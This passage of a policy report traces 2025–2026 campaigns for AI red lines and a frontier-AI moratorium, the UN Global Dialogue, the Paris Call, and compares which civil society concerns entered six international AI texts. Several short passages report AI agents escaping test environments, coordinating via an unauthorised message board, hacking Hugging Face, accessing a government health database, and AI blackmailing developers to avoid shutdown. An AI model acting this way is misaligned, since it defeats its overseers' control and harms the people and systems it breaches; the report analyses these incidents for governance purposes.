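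Aneja and Gupta also criticised the absence of the United States, though their other description, that it stayed "peripheral", fits better. G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* summarises a statement by Katy Strickland on behalf of the US, in which she supported wide adoption of AI and treating industry as a full partner.

On 8 July, civil society groups, academics and UN bodies held a day of meetings for 180 people in the same UN building. Seventy of the attendees came from civil society and 19 from governments, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). López and Tammsaar came to discuss the Dialogue and acknowledged that it had not reached everyone. Participants complained that the UN did not show how outside contributions affected the results. They also called money the largest and least discussed part of the gap between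 rich and poor countries in AI.

One session that day combined the safety and equity agendas. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI presented its plan to publish a report on AI safety in poorer countries in time for the 2027 summit in Switzerland. Its members pointed out that users can get around a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data, a danger that tests covering only the major languages miss.

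### What the coalitions wanted

Two coalitions set out their position three days before the Dialogue in the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They wrote that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while people in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They had five demands:

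- End "AI extractivism", meaning this one-sided use of Southern labour and resources.
- Apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which comes from environmental law. It holds that all countries share a duty to act, but those that have done more damage and have more money must do more.
- Make companies answer for harm in their data and AI supply chains.
- Design rules on data that serve global equity.
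- Invest in publicly owned computing power for the whole world.

On 31 July, the same two coalitions published the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) with the Global Digital Rights Coalition, MAP-AI and the civil society members of the Gender in Digital Coalition. The report was well timed and well targeted, because the coalitions addressed many of their requests to López and Tammsaar, who were still writing their summary and would not publish it for more than five weeks.

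The five coalitions wanted the co-chairs to make a "precautionary approach" the baseline for developing and using AI. They also asked for compulsory assessments of environmental and human rights risks across the supply chain, with published results, internationally comparable measures, and a say for affected communities. They called AI's environmental footprint "structural, not incidental". They argued that sexual deepfakes and disinformation aimed at women are safety failures in their own right, and wanted developers to assess a system's effects on women before releasing it.

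Their most specific request was to ban or suspend certain uses of AI. These included mass surveillance using facial or other biometric data, social scoring that leads to worse treatment, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force, and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Safety groups have prioritized the last item since before Bletchley.

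The coalitions cited the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI in support. In that resolution, governments rejected AI that cannot comply with human rights law but did not name any such systems. Naming them in the summary would have made it much easier to tell whether a government was ignoring the resolution. Global Partners Digital (2026) had also asked the co-chairs on 3 July to include red lines in the official outcome. Other campaigners were also pressing for red lines outside the UN.

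### What the co-chairs wrote

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. Like the chair's summary at Bletchley, it is not binding. Its most important passage describes four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. The table compares these areas with the coalitions' main requests.

| Request | Closest match in the four areas of convergence | Level |
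|---|---|---|
| Global public computing power | "Sustained investment" and "access to relevant technologies and resources" | Mention, with no payer or owner named |
| Help for countries to govern AI and their own data, not just use AI | Building capacity, "not access alone" | Mention |
| Recognition that human rights law already applies to AI | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" | Mention of rights, not of law |
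| Greater duties for richer countries | "Strengthened international cooperation" | Absent |
| Precaution as the baseline | AI's opportunities should be "weighed against its risks" | Absent |
| Bans or moratoria on named uses | None | Absent |
| Compulsory impact assessments | None | Absent |
| Recognition of AI's environmental costs | None | Absent |
| Gender as a basic part of safety | None | Absent |
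| Accountability of companies | None | Absent |

The rest of the summary describes the discussions. A request that appears only there is weaker evidence of agreement, because somebody may have raised it without others agreeing.

The co-chairs' position matches the coalitions' most closely on capacity. The coalitions had written that countries should be able to "generate, steward, and govern" data as well as use AI systems. The co-chairs also went beyond access and, according to CADE, stressed the ability of developing countries "to develop, shape and govern AI". But capacity-building was already in the resolution, and developing countries' governments had wanted it since the Compact talks, so those governments are at least as likely as the coalitions to be the source of the co-chairs' emphasis.

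Protecting children became an area of convergence, and children were the only group the co-chairs singled out for protection. This idea also had powerful supporters. Secretary-General António Guterres had told the opening session that any agreement must put children's safety first, according to Xinhua. General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock spoke at the same session about sexual deepfakes and cited an estimate that 96% target women and girls, but protecting women did not become an area of convergence.

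Lack of access to the co-chairs does not seem to have been the main obstacle to the other requests. Guterres had named red lines to protect human rights and openness about AI's environmental footprint among his four priorities, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 1*, but neither is in the four areas of convergence. The first area repeats the 2025 resolution's list of AI's implications, from social to technical, which did not include the environment. The most likely reason for the omissions is that governments disagreed about these subjects, since even the UN Secretary-General's support did not get them included. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

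### Governments divided over rights

Governments' statements show that one of their deepest disagreements was over human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, found that the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did the statements of Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. But the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance "grounded in international human rights law".

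The division is not simply between rich and poor countries, since Japan is a wealthy democracy and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. That bloc has more than 130 members and can include in a statement only what all of them will accept, so leaving rights out does not necessarily mean opposing them. Still, its members evidently found it easier to agree on development than on rights. The analysis concluded that the Dialogue could most realistically produce commitments on access to AI and the ability to govern it.

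Campaign groups from the Global South want both development and rights, but have different allies for each. Group of 77 governments are their natural partners on computing power, data and money, but some of these governments run the surveillance and automated welfare systems that the groups want to restrict. For limits on those systems, the groups can look to the EU and Uruguay, but European governments would probably resist common but differentiated responsibilities because they would be among those paying. China is also an awkward partner because, although it speaks alongside the Group of 77, the two Southern coalitions blame its corporations as well as American ones.

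A civil society group that demands rights protections before access to AI gives its government a chance to dismiss the demand as another condition imposed by the Global North. If it puts access first, it may help officials acquire AI without any of the safeguards it wants.

The coalitions respond by framing development itself as a matter of rights. In their July report, they asked governments to treat AI as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one", and placed labour conditions, environmental limits and a fair share of the profits under economic, social and cultural rights. This is sensible because governments that dislike criticism over surveillance have often championed rights to health, education and work. The approach is absent from the four areas of convergence, which list capacity and human rights separately and call for investment only under capacity.

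Southern groups don't fully agree among themselves, either. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance want the public to own more of the world's computing power. Aneja and Gupta doubt that more AI is desirable.

### Demands for New York

The debate changed soon after the co-chairs published their summary. In mid-September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development and warned of loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, a commentary written with Bogantes Zamora, Finlay (2026) responded with proposals close to those of safety organisations. They wanted independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release, and developers to publish their safety protocols. They also asked the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the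 company pledges made in Seoul.

On 2 October, MAP-AI (2026) published an open letter with 80 endorsers, including organisations and individual experts. They welcomed the attention to AI's risks but insisted that the executives' warnings should not draw attention away from harms that researchers and campaigners had documented for years, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers.

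They recommended that governments base both their own AI rules and international cooperation on human rights law. They also said governments should not use urgency as a reason to write rules behind closed doors, because doing so could let companies capture the process or governments overreach. Finally, they recommended that governments develop several connected initiatives instead of one comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. Under this plan, the UN would build agreement on a basic set of issues, while the AI summits would raise money and hold governments and companies to their promises.

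The letter's endorsers were more cautious than some of their allies. Aneja and Gupta had argued in August that the UN could not keep relying on "broad principles and voluntary cooperation", and wanted compulsory disclosure and enforceable red lines. MAP-AI asked leading companies to commit to international guidelines on responsible business and to the principles of the Global Network Initiative, which co-runs MAP-AI. MAP-AI may be more willing to settle for voluntary standards because the initiative has corporate members, though a treaty that major powers refuse to join would not bind them either.

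The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair it. Groups have made several practical requests:

- The five coalitions want help with visas, more online and regional consultations, and a way for people who cannot attend or get the floor to contribute. They also want the new co-chairs to consult people at the Internet Governance Forum, which meets between the two Dialogues.
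- Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a trust fund to pay for participants from poorer countries, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel.
- Aneja and Gupta want permanent regional forums with the money and authority to influence the agenda, and a formal way for evidence from affected communities to reach it.
- Organisers of a proposed "Citizens' Track" want to link hundreds of local assemblies to the Dialogue.

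The next co-chairs will also have a harder task than López and Tammsaar did. They must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. An agreed text would carry more weight than a summary by two ambassadors, but campaigners will find it harder to influence. The co-chairs' mandate calls for "intergovernmental consultations", so states may keep the negotiations to themselves, as they did with the Compact. Groups that want the text to include red lines or environmental costs will need governments willing to propose them.

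## Campaigns for red lines and a moratorium, 2025 to 2026

"Red lines" are uses or behaviours of AI that campaigners want governments to prohibit everywhere. Safety organisations had campaigned for them at the UN for ten months when, in July 2026, five civil society coalitions asked the Dialogue's co-chairs for bans. That autumn, rights groups went further and called for a halt to frontier AI. The safety and rights camps had never been so close, and governments began to write about loss of control again. But by early December, governments had not reached the agreement either camp wanted.

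### A call with a deadline

The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the red lines campaign at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, which ran the expert consultation before the Paris summit, manage the campaign. Signatories to their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

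More than 200 people signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though not the companies' chief executives (Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*). The list has since grown to over 300 people and 90 organisations. It includes the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI, but also digital rights groups such as the Manushya Foundation and Paradigm Initiative. Connected by Data, which helped organise the 2023 open letter criticising the Bletchley summit for its preoccupation with remote risks, also signed. The largest rights organisations, including Amnesty International, Access Now and Article 19, are not on the list, and neither are any trade unions.

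The organisers did not commit themselves to particular red lines, and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They give ten examples:

- *Uses of AI:* control of nuclear weapons, killing without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, posing as a human, sexual abuse or manipulation of children, and persuasion of whole populations by systems better at it than human experts.
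- *Behaviours of AI:* large-scale cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, copying or improving itself without permission, and any system that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it.

Governments had already accepted some of these red lines in principle. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021. The organisers wanted to turn such promises into a treaty, with national regulators to license advanced systems and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance.

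Transformer noted that the original statement did not specify any red lines and predicted that American opposition would prevent concrete results. Leaving them out made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign together, but the statement, like the open letter before Bletchley, gave diplomats no wording to propose.

The organisers answer American opposition by arguing that countries without the largest armies have made treaties before, such as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The comparison is limited because most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and a treaty without those two countries would not bind the developers at home. Other countries would have to use access to their markets as leverage.

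The campaign also missed its early milestones. Its organisers had suggested that governments endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and define a fuller set at the UN Dialogue in July, but governments did neither. The organisers reported having contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and holding six workshops, at which the same six dangers kept coming up. Because the organisers chose whom to invite, this is weak evidence of agreement among governments.

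### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement against superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The signatories want a prohibition on developing such systems until scientists broadly agree that developers will build them "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building them. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full wording.

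The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, whereas this ban would last until specific conditions were met. The ban would also apply to technology that did not yet exist, so people could sign without objecting to any current product.

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) noted the unusual mix of signatories, which included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Hinton, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including that of Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief who had also signed the red lines call. But the support was broader among well-known individuals than among organisations.

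Unions joined the campaign in March 2026, when the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the main American union confederation, had earlier backed the open letter against the Bletchley summit. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI also endorsed the declaration. Its goal of keeping humans in charge of AI covers both the management of workers by algorithms and the risk that a laboratory cannot switch off its model.

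### The UN rights chief takes up both agendas

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, as safety groups had argued for years. He also complained that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI", an argument rights groups had been making for years.

Türk asked the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification of AI safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). He said that AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off is "too powerful". *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that both had precedents. In July, OpenAI had confirmed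 that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

On 14 September, Türk wrote to states and AI developers, warning of "unprecedented risks" and asking for urgent action (CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026)). Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had supported him (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026)). Amodei's call did not prompt the letter, since Türk had announced on 7 September that he would write to companies. It is also hard to credit the 2026 campaigns with the letter, because Türk's office had been calling for moratoria on high-risk systems before they began.

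### Rights groups call for a moratorium

On 29 September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). IFEX is an international network of free expression organisations.

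These groups describe themselves as rights and justice organisations. They list digital rights, labour, corporate accountability, gender, race, education, the environment and civil liberties as their areas of work, but not AI safety. They gave joint rather than individual reasons for signing. They wrote that experts warn of "an existential threat to humanity" and that AI is already enabling fraud, speeding up surveillance and weapons, removing entry-level jobs and concentrating wealth. They attribute the extinction warning to others and say they have documented the present harms themselves. They still used extreme risk as a reason to act, whereas critics of Bletchley had treated it as a distraction. On 30 September the Business and Human Rights Centre, which monitors companies' conduct, ran an opinion piece headlined *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

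The signatories want governments to start negotiating a binding agreement and investors to stop financing frontier AI. They set five conditions for ending the moratorium:

1. Independent bodies assess advanced models before release, against agreed standards for safety and human rights, and certify that people can contain them and shut them down.
2. Companies disclose serious incidents, failed tests and what they spend on safety.
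3. Companies must check for human rights and environmental harm throughout their supply chains, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it.
5. Governments strictly control AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Three of these closely resemble demands that the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, had made five days earlier in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The institute wanted licences before development and before release, liability for companies and criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". It also wanted countries to close their markets to companies that did not meet basic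 safety requirements.

The rights groups asked for more than the safety group. Aguirre wanted to stop particular capabilities, while the moratorium would cover every frontier model and, taken literally, withdraw ones that people already use. The call is also less precise about its scope than the 2023 pause letter, which named GPT-4 as its limit. The 2026 signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm", a definition that governments and companies could dispute at length.

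### Where the prohibitions overlap

The table compares three sets of prohibitions. The safety column draws on the Future of Life Institute's demands before the Paris summit and in September 2026. The rights column draws on the moratorium call, the coalitions' July list and a June 2026 statement on AI in warfare.

| Prohibition | Safety group | Rights groups | Examples in the red lines call |
|---|---|---|---|
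| AI that improves itself beyond human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that kills without human control | Yes | Yes, and any AI in the "kill chain" | Yes |
| Deception and manipulation | AI that deceives people | Manipulative design | Posing as human; mass persuasion |
| Cyberattacks by AI | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| AI that copies itself or seeks power | Yes | Only under a general ban on uncontrollable capabilities | Copying only |
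| Biometric mass surveillance and social scoring | Not named | Yes | Mass surveillance and social scoring |

The concerns of rights groups and safety groups overlap most where a system could kill many people or escape control. The main remaining difference is clear in the case of surveillance, which rights groups oppose even when the system works exactly as its owner intends. Safety groups mostly worry about systems that do what nobody intended or that give dangerous abilities to anyone who asks. To accommodate both camps, the organisers of the red lines call divided their examples into a list of uses and a list of behaviours.

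Campaigns that seek limits on military AI can also differ on what to prohibit. The red lines call would prohibit weapons that kill without "meaningful human control". Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asked companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain altogether. More than 200 organisations and individuals joined Amnesty and Access Now in that demand, according to Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*. The red lines call might allow a strike in which software picks the target and an officer approves it, but the joint statement would rule out supplying the software.

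The groups were not working closely together, either. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four other open letters published between July and October 2026. Each came from a different group: AI company employees, people who evaluate AI systems, think tank researchers, and MAP-AI, whose supporters come mainly from the Global South. All four letters asked for independent oversight, yet few people signed more than one, and the organisers had worked separately at almost the same time. Pielemeier runs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads MAP-AI and promotes coordination between such groups, so he has an interest in finding that they don't coordinate enough. But the moratorium call and Aguirre's statement also made similar demands within days of each other, with no sign of joint drafting. The camps seem to have reached similar positions by reacting to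 the same events.

### What leaders told the General Assembly

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that AI must stay under human control. France did not sign it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

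The next day António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his last address to the leaders as Secretary-General. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the members. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who had rejected global governance in New Delhi, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

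American opposition was partial, since the United States also reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. But a red lines treaty needs shared rules and someone to verify them, which Trump and Kratsios refused. Rights groups worried separately that surveillance would drop out of the discussion. Access Now's *From surveillance to governance* (2026) announced a side event that week on "recentering human rights in the UN AI agenda".

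Governments moved further on autonomous weapons. During the same week, the Future of Life Institute, six governments, the UN human rights office and others sponsored a forum where ministers called for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in November. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reported that a UN arms conference agreed on 21 November to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments left open whether it will be binding. States had been discussing the subject for 13 years, so the 2025 red lines campaign deserves little of the credit.

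### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November President Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

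The published copies do not name a drafter. The signatories refer to the consensus in "today's discussions" in a document they signed the same day, so French officials probably wrote most of it beforehand. The copies differ, so someone was still editing the text late. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, and the French presidency's copy, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification".

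Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and industry figures, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The Canadian copy of the declaration names four civil society signatories, none of them a rights group or a union: Bengio's AI safety organisation LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer listed the company Sakana AI or any civil society signatories.

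The table sets the campaigns' demands from that autumn against the fuller Dutch copy.

| Demand | What the Paris Call contains | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses or capabilities | None | Absent |
| Shared limits on risk | A "common framework" for evaluating models and managing risk, still to be written | Commitment, but not to limits |
| A way to shut systems down | Developers will "implement fail-safe mechanisms", including during training and internal use | Commitment |
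| Independent assessment | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Qualified commitment |
| Disclosure of incidents | Reporting and early warning; signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | Vague commitment |
| Liability | Policy makers "recognize the need" for laws to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Mention |
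| Human rights and environmental checks | None | Absent |

CeSIA, which co-manages the red lines campaign, said the Paris Call was weak because it set no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, since companies had promised in Seoul to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and the obvious next step was to agree on common ones. The Call also has no deadline for its framework and no penalty for ignoring it. Its shutdown promise covers only operations a developer controls, which excludes copies of freely available models running on other people's computers.

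Other members of the red lines campaign thought the text worth supporting. Bengio signed both documents, as did Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society and signed the Paris Call on behalf of AI Safety Connect. They had some reasons to support it, since governments and companies named loss of control and model "misalignment", agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a public repository, and promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Outside the negotiations, the French campaign group Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty (Boero, 2026, in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*).

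The Paris Call offered rights groups less than the February 2025 Paris summit statement, which had named several of their concerns. The Paris Call is almost entirely about frontier AI and does not contain the word "rights".

### New promises for 2027

On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The red lines campaign had wanted an agreement by the end of 2026, almost a year before Guterres's deadline. He leaves office before that deadline, and his successor need not adopt the plan.

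A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026) had already reported on 9 November that the British government wanted to take international AI norms to the G20.

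Both camps care about three of the four subjects, but prohibitions are not among them. Because the G20 includes the United States and China, the Compact is potentially more useful than the Paris Call but also harder to agree on. In New Delhi, both countries signed an entirely voluntary text. Campaigners who want red lines in the Compact have a year to propose wording, much longer than they had before most of the summits.

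### Campaigns or events?

The red lines organisers had been making the same request since September 2025, with little response in New Delhi or Geneva. Governments became much more active in September 2026, after AI systems had caused real incidents that summer. As the General Assembly opened, the UN's scientific panel described how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. These incidents probably did more than any open letter to persuade governments that loss of control was a practical problem.

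Company insiders added to the pressure. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, warning of human extinction and accusing the company and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Public attention then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). The moratorium call begins with developers' admission that they need to slow down.

The wording of the official texts also suggests the companies' influence. In July, over 1,200 employees of leading AI firms signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei adopted the phrase on 12 September, and ten days later Guterres spoke of "responsible pacing". At the Security Council, the executives asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of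 incidents. The Paris Call's main commitments cover both. They are closer to these requests than to anything in the red lines or moratorium calls, and several of the same companies signed the Paris Call.

Campaigns and events were overlapping causes. Pielemeier notes that two nonprofits helped to organise the employees' statement. One of them, Encode, had signed the red lines call, as had OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Years of argument by safety organisations helped to shape how people inside the companies understood the incidents, although nobody can measure how much.

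The moratorium call's influence is easier to judge. The call appeared after the General Assembly's debate, so it cannot have influenced the speeches there. It appeared early enough to influence the Paris Call and the proposals by Guterres and Burnham, but none of the three includes a moratorium.

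## Whose concerns entered the final texts

No prohibition appears in six of the main international AI texts since 2023: the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi declarations, the Paris statement, the AI chapter of the Global Digital Compact, and the areas of convergence in the UN co-chairs' 2026 summary. Campaigners' other concerns do appear, but some in more of the texts than others. For example, all six address poorer countries' access to AI, but only one mentions children.

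### Ten concerns in six texts

The table uses the same levels as the earlier cases: mention, commitment and mechanism. Where a concern appears more than once in a text, the cell gives the highest level. The last column covers only the co-chairs' four areas of convergence, because the rest of their summary includes points that other participants may not have agreed with.

| Concern | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Compact (AI chapter), 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | UN co-chairs, 2026 |
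|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm and loss of control | Mechanism | Mechanism | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Human rights | Mention | Mention | Commitment | Mention | Absent | Mention |
| Discrimination | Mention | Mention | Absent | Mention | Absent | Absent |
| Workers | Mention | Absent | Commitment | Mechanism | Mention | Absent |
| Children | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mention |
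| Environment | Absent | Mention | Commitment | Mechanism | Mention | Absent |
| Concentrated corporate power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mention | Absent | Absent |
| Capacity and access for poorer countries | Mention | Mention | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mention | Mention |
| Prohibitions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Civil society's own participation | Mention | Commitment | Mechanism | Mention | Mention | Mention |

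The workers row is a good one to check because it contains all four codes. The wording comes from the copies published by the UK government for Bletchley and Seoul (*Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, 2024), the United Nations for the Compact, the AI Action Summit for Paris, the Embassy of India in Belgrade for New Delhi, and the UN Innovation Network for the co-chairs.

- *Bletchley:* Governments listed "employment" among the areas where AI is already in use, and wrote that AI poses "significant risks" in those areas. They named the problem but promised nothing specific about it, so this is a mention.
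- *Seoul:* Leaders referred to AI's "impact on our economies and societies" but not to jobs or workers. The concern is absent.
- *Compact:* Governments wrote that they "will govern" AI in the public interest, including through "efforts to address potential negative impacts" on labour and employment. This is a commitment.
- *Paris:* Governments backed a "network of Observatories" to study AI's effects on the job market. A network is a body, so this is a mechanism.
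- *New Delhi:* Governments encouraged "skilling and reskilling" and took note of voluntary principles. This is a mention, and only of training.
- *UN co-chairs:* They listed skills among the things that some countries lack. That belongs under capacity, and they wrote nothing about jobs or working conditions, so the concern is absent.

This row also shows a weakness of the scale, which records the form of a promise but not its value. The Paris observatories get the highest code even though they only study jobs and do not protect any.

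Some cells were hard to classify. The Seoul leaders named neither catastrophic harm nor loss of control. Their cell is marked "mechanism" because they backed the creation of government AI safety institutes and annexed the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Computer Weekly reported that they had agreed to launch an international network of these institutes. A stricter reader could mark the cell "absent". The Compact's mechanism on capacity is also limited, consisting mainly of a request that the Secretary-General propose, by a set session of the General Assembly, ways to fund capacity-building. References to gender equality or gender diversity count as mentions of discrimination, which is generous to Paris and Seoul.

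The table's findings also depend on which texts it covers. Ministers described Bengio's scientific report and the AI Safety Institute to the UK Parliament as separate results of the Bletchley summit, alongside the Declaration. Including the Seoul ministers' statement would change the table's entry for workers at that summit to a mention. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, governments promised in that statement to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". The table also omits other chapters of the Compact, which contain commitments on children and discrimination and a principle on market power, and the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024, the closest governments came to a prohibition.

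### Access did better than protection

Only seven of the sixty cells contain a mechanism. Two concern the safety of frontier AI and two concern capacity. The other three are the job observatories, an observatory on AI's energy use, and the UN's Global Dialogue. These seven bodies study, fund, test or discuss AI, but none can stop a company from releasing a system or compensate anyone a system has harmed.

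Human rights are mentioned in five of the six texts, but only in the Compact did governments make a commitment on them, to manage AI's benefits and risks "in full respect" of human rights law. Civil society's participation appears in all six, but the only mechanism for it is the UN's yearly Dialogue. Judging by the complaints at the Global Network Initiative's Geneva meeting, taking part in the Dialogue does not yet amount to influence over its results.

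The equity agenda's aim of giving poorer countries a share of AI's benefits fared much better than its aim of protecting people from AI and from those who own it. Every text supports the first aim, at least in words. On the second, half of the texts mention discrimination, one mentions corporate power, and none rules out any use of AI. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, lists four priorities that António Guterres presented in Geneva, of which only capacity became an area of convergence.

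Negotiators included access to AI, the priority that Southern governments pressed hardest, though four of the six texts only mention it. This complicates Okolo and Raji's argument that Western governments and companies often sideline the priorities of the Global Majority. But Okolo and Raji are also concerned with who controls the infrastructure and sets the standards, and on those issues the texts offer poorer countries little beyond a seat at the UN.

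### Pressure, hosts and reluctant signatories

Civil society pressure by itself explains little about which concerns entered the final texts. Campaigners complained about the power of large companies before Bletchley in 2023 and before the Geneva Dialogue in 2026, but the texts mention the issue only once, in Paris. The campaigners' failure to secure prohibitions is weaker evidence, because the red lines campaign began in September 2025, after governments had finished four of the six texts.

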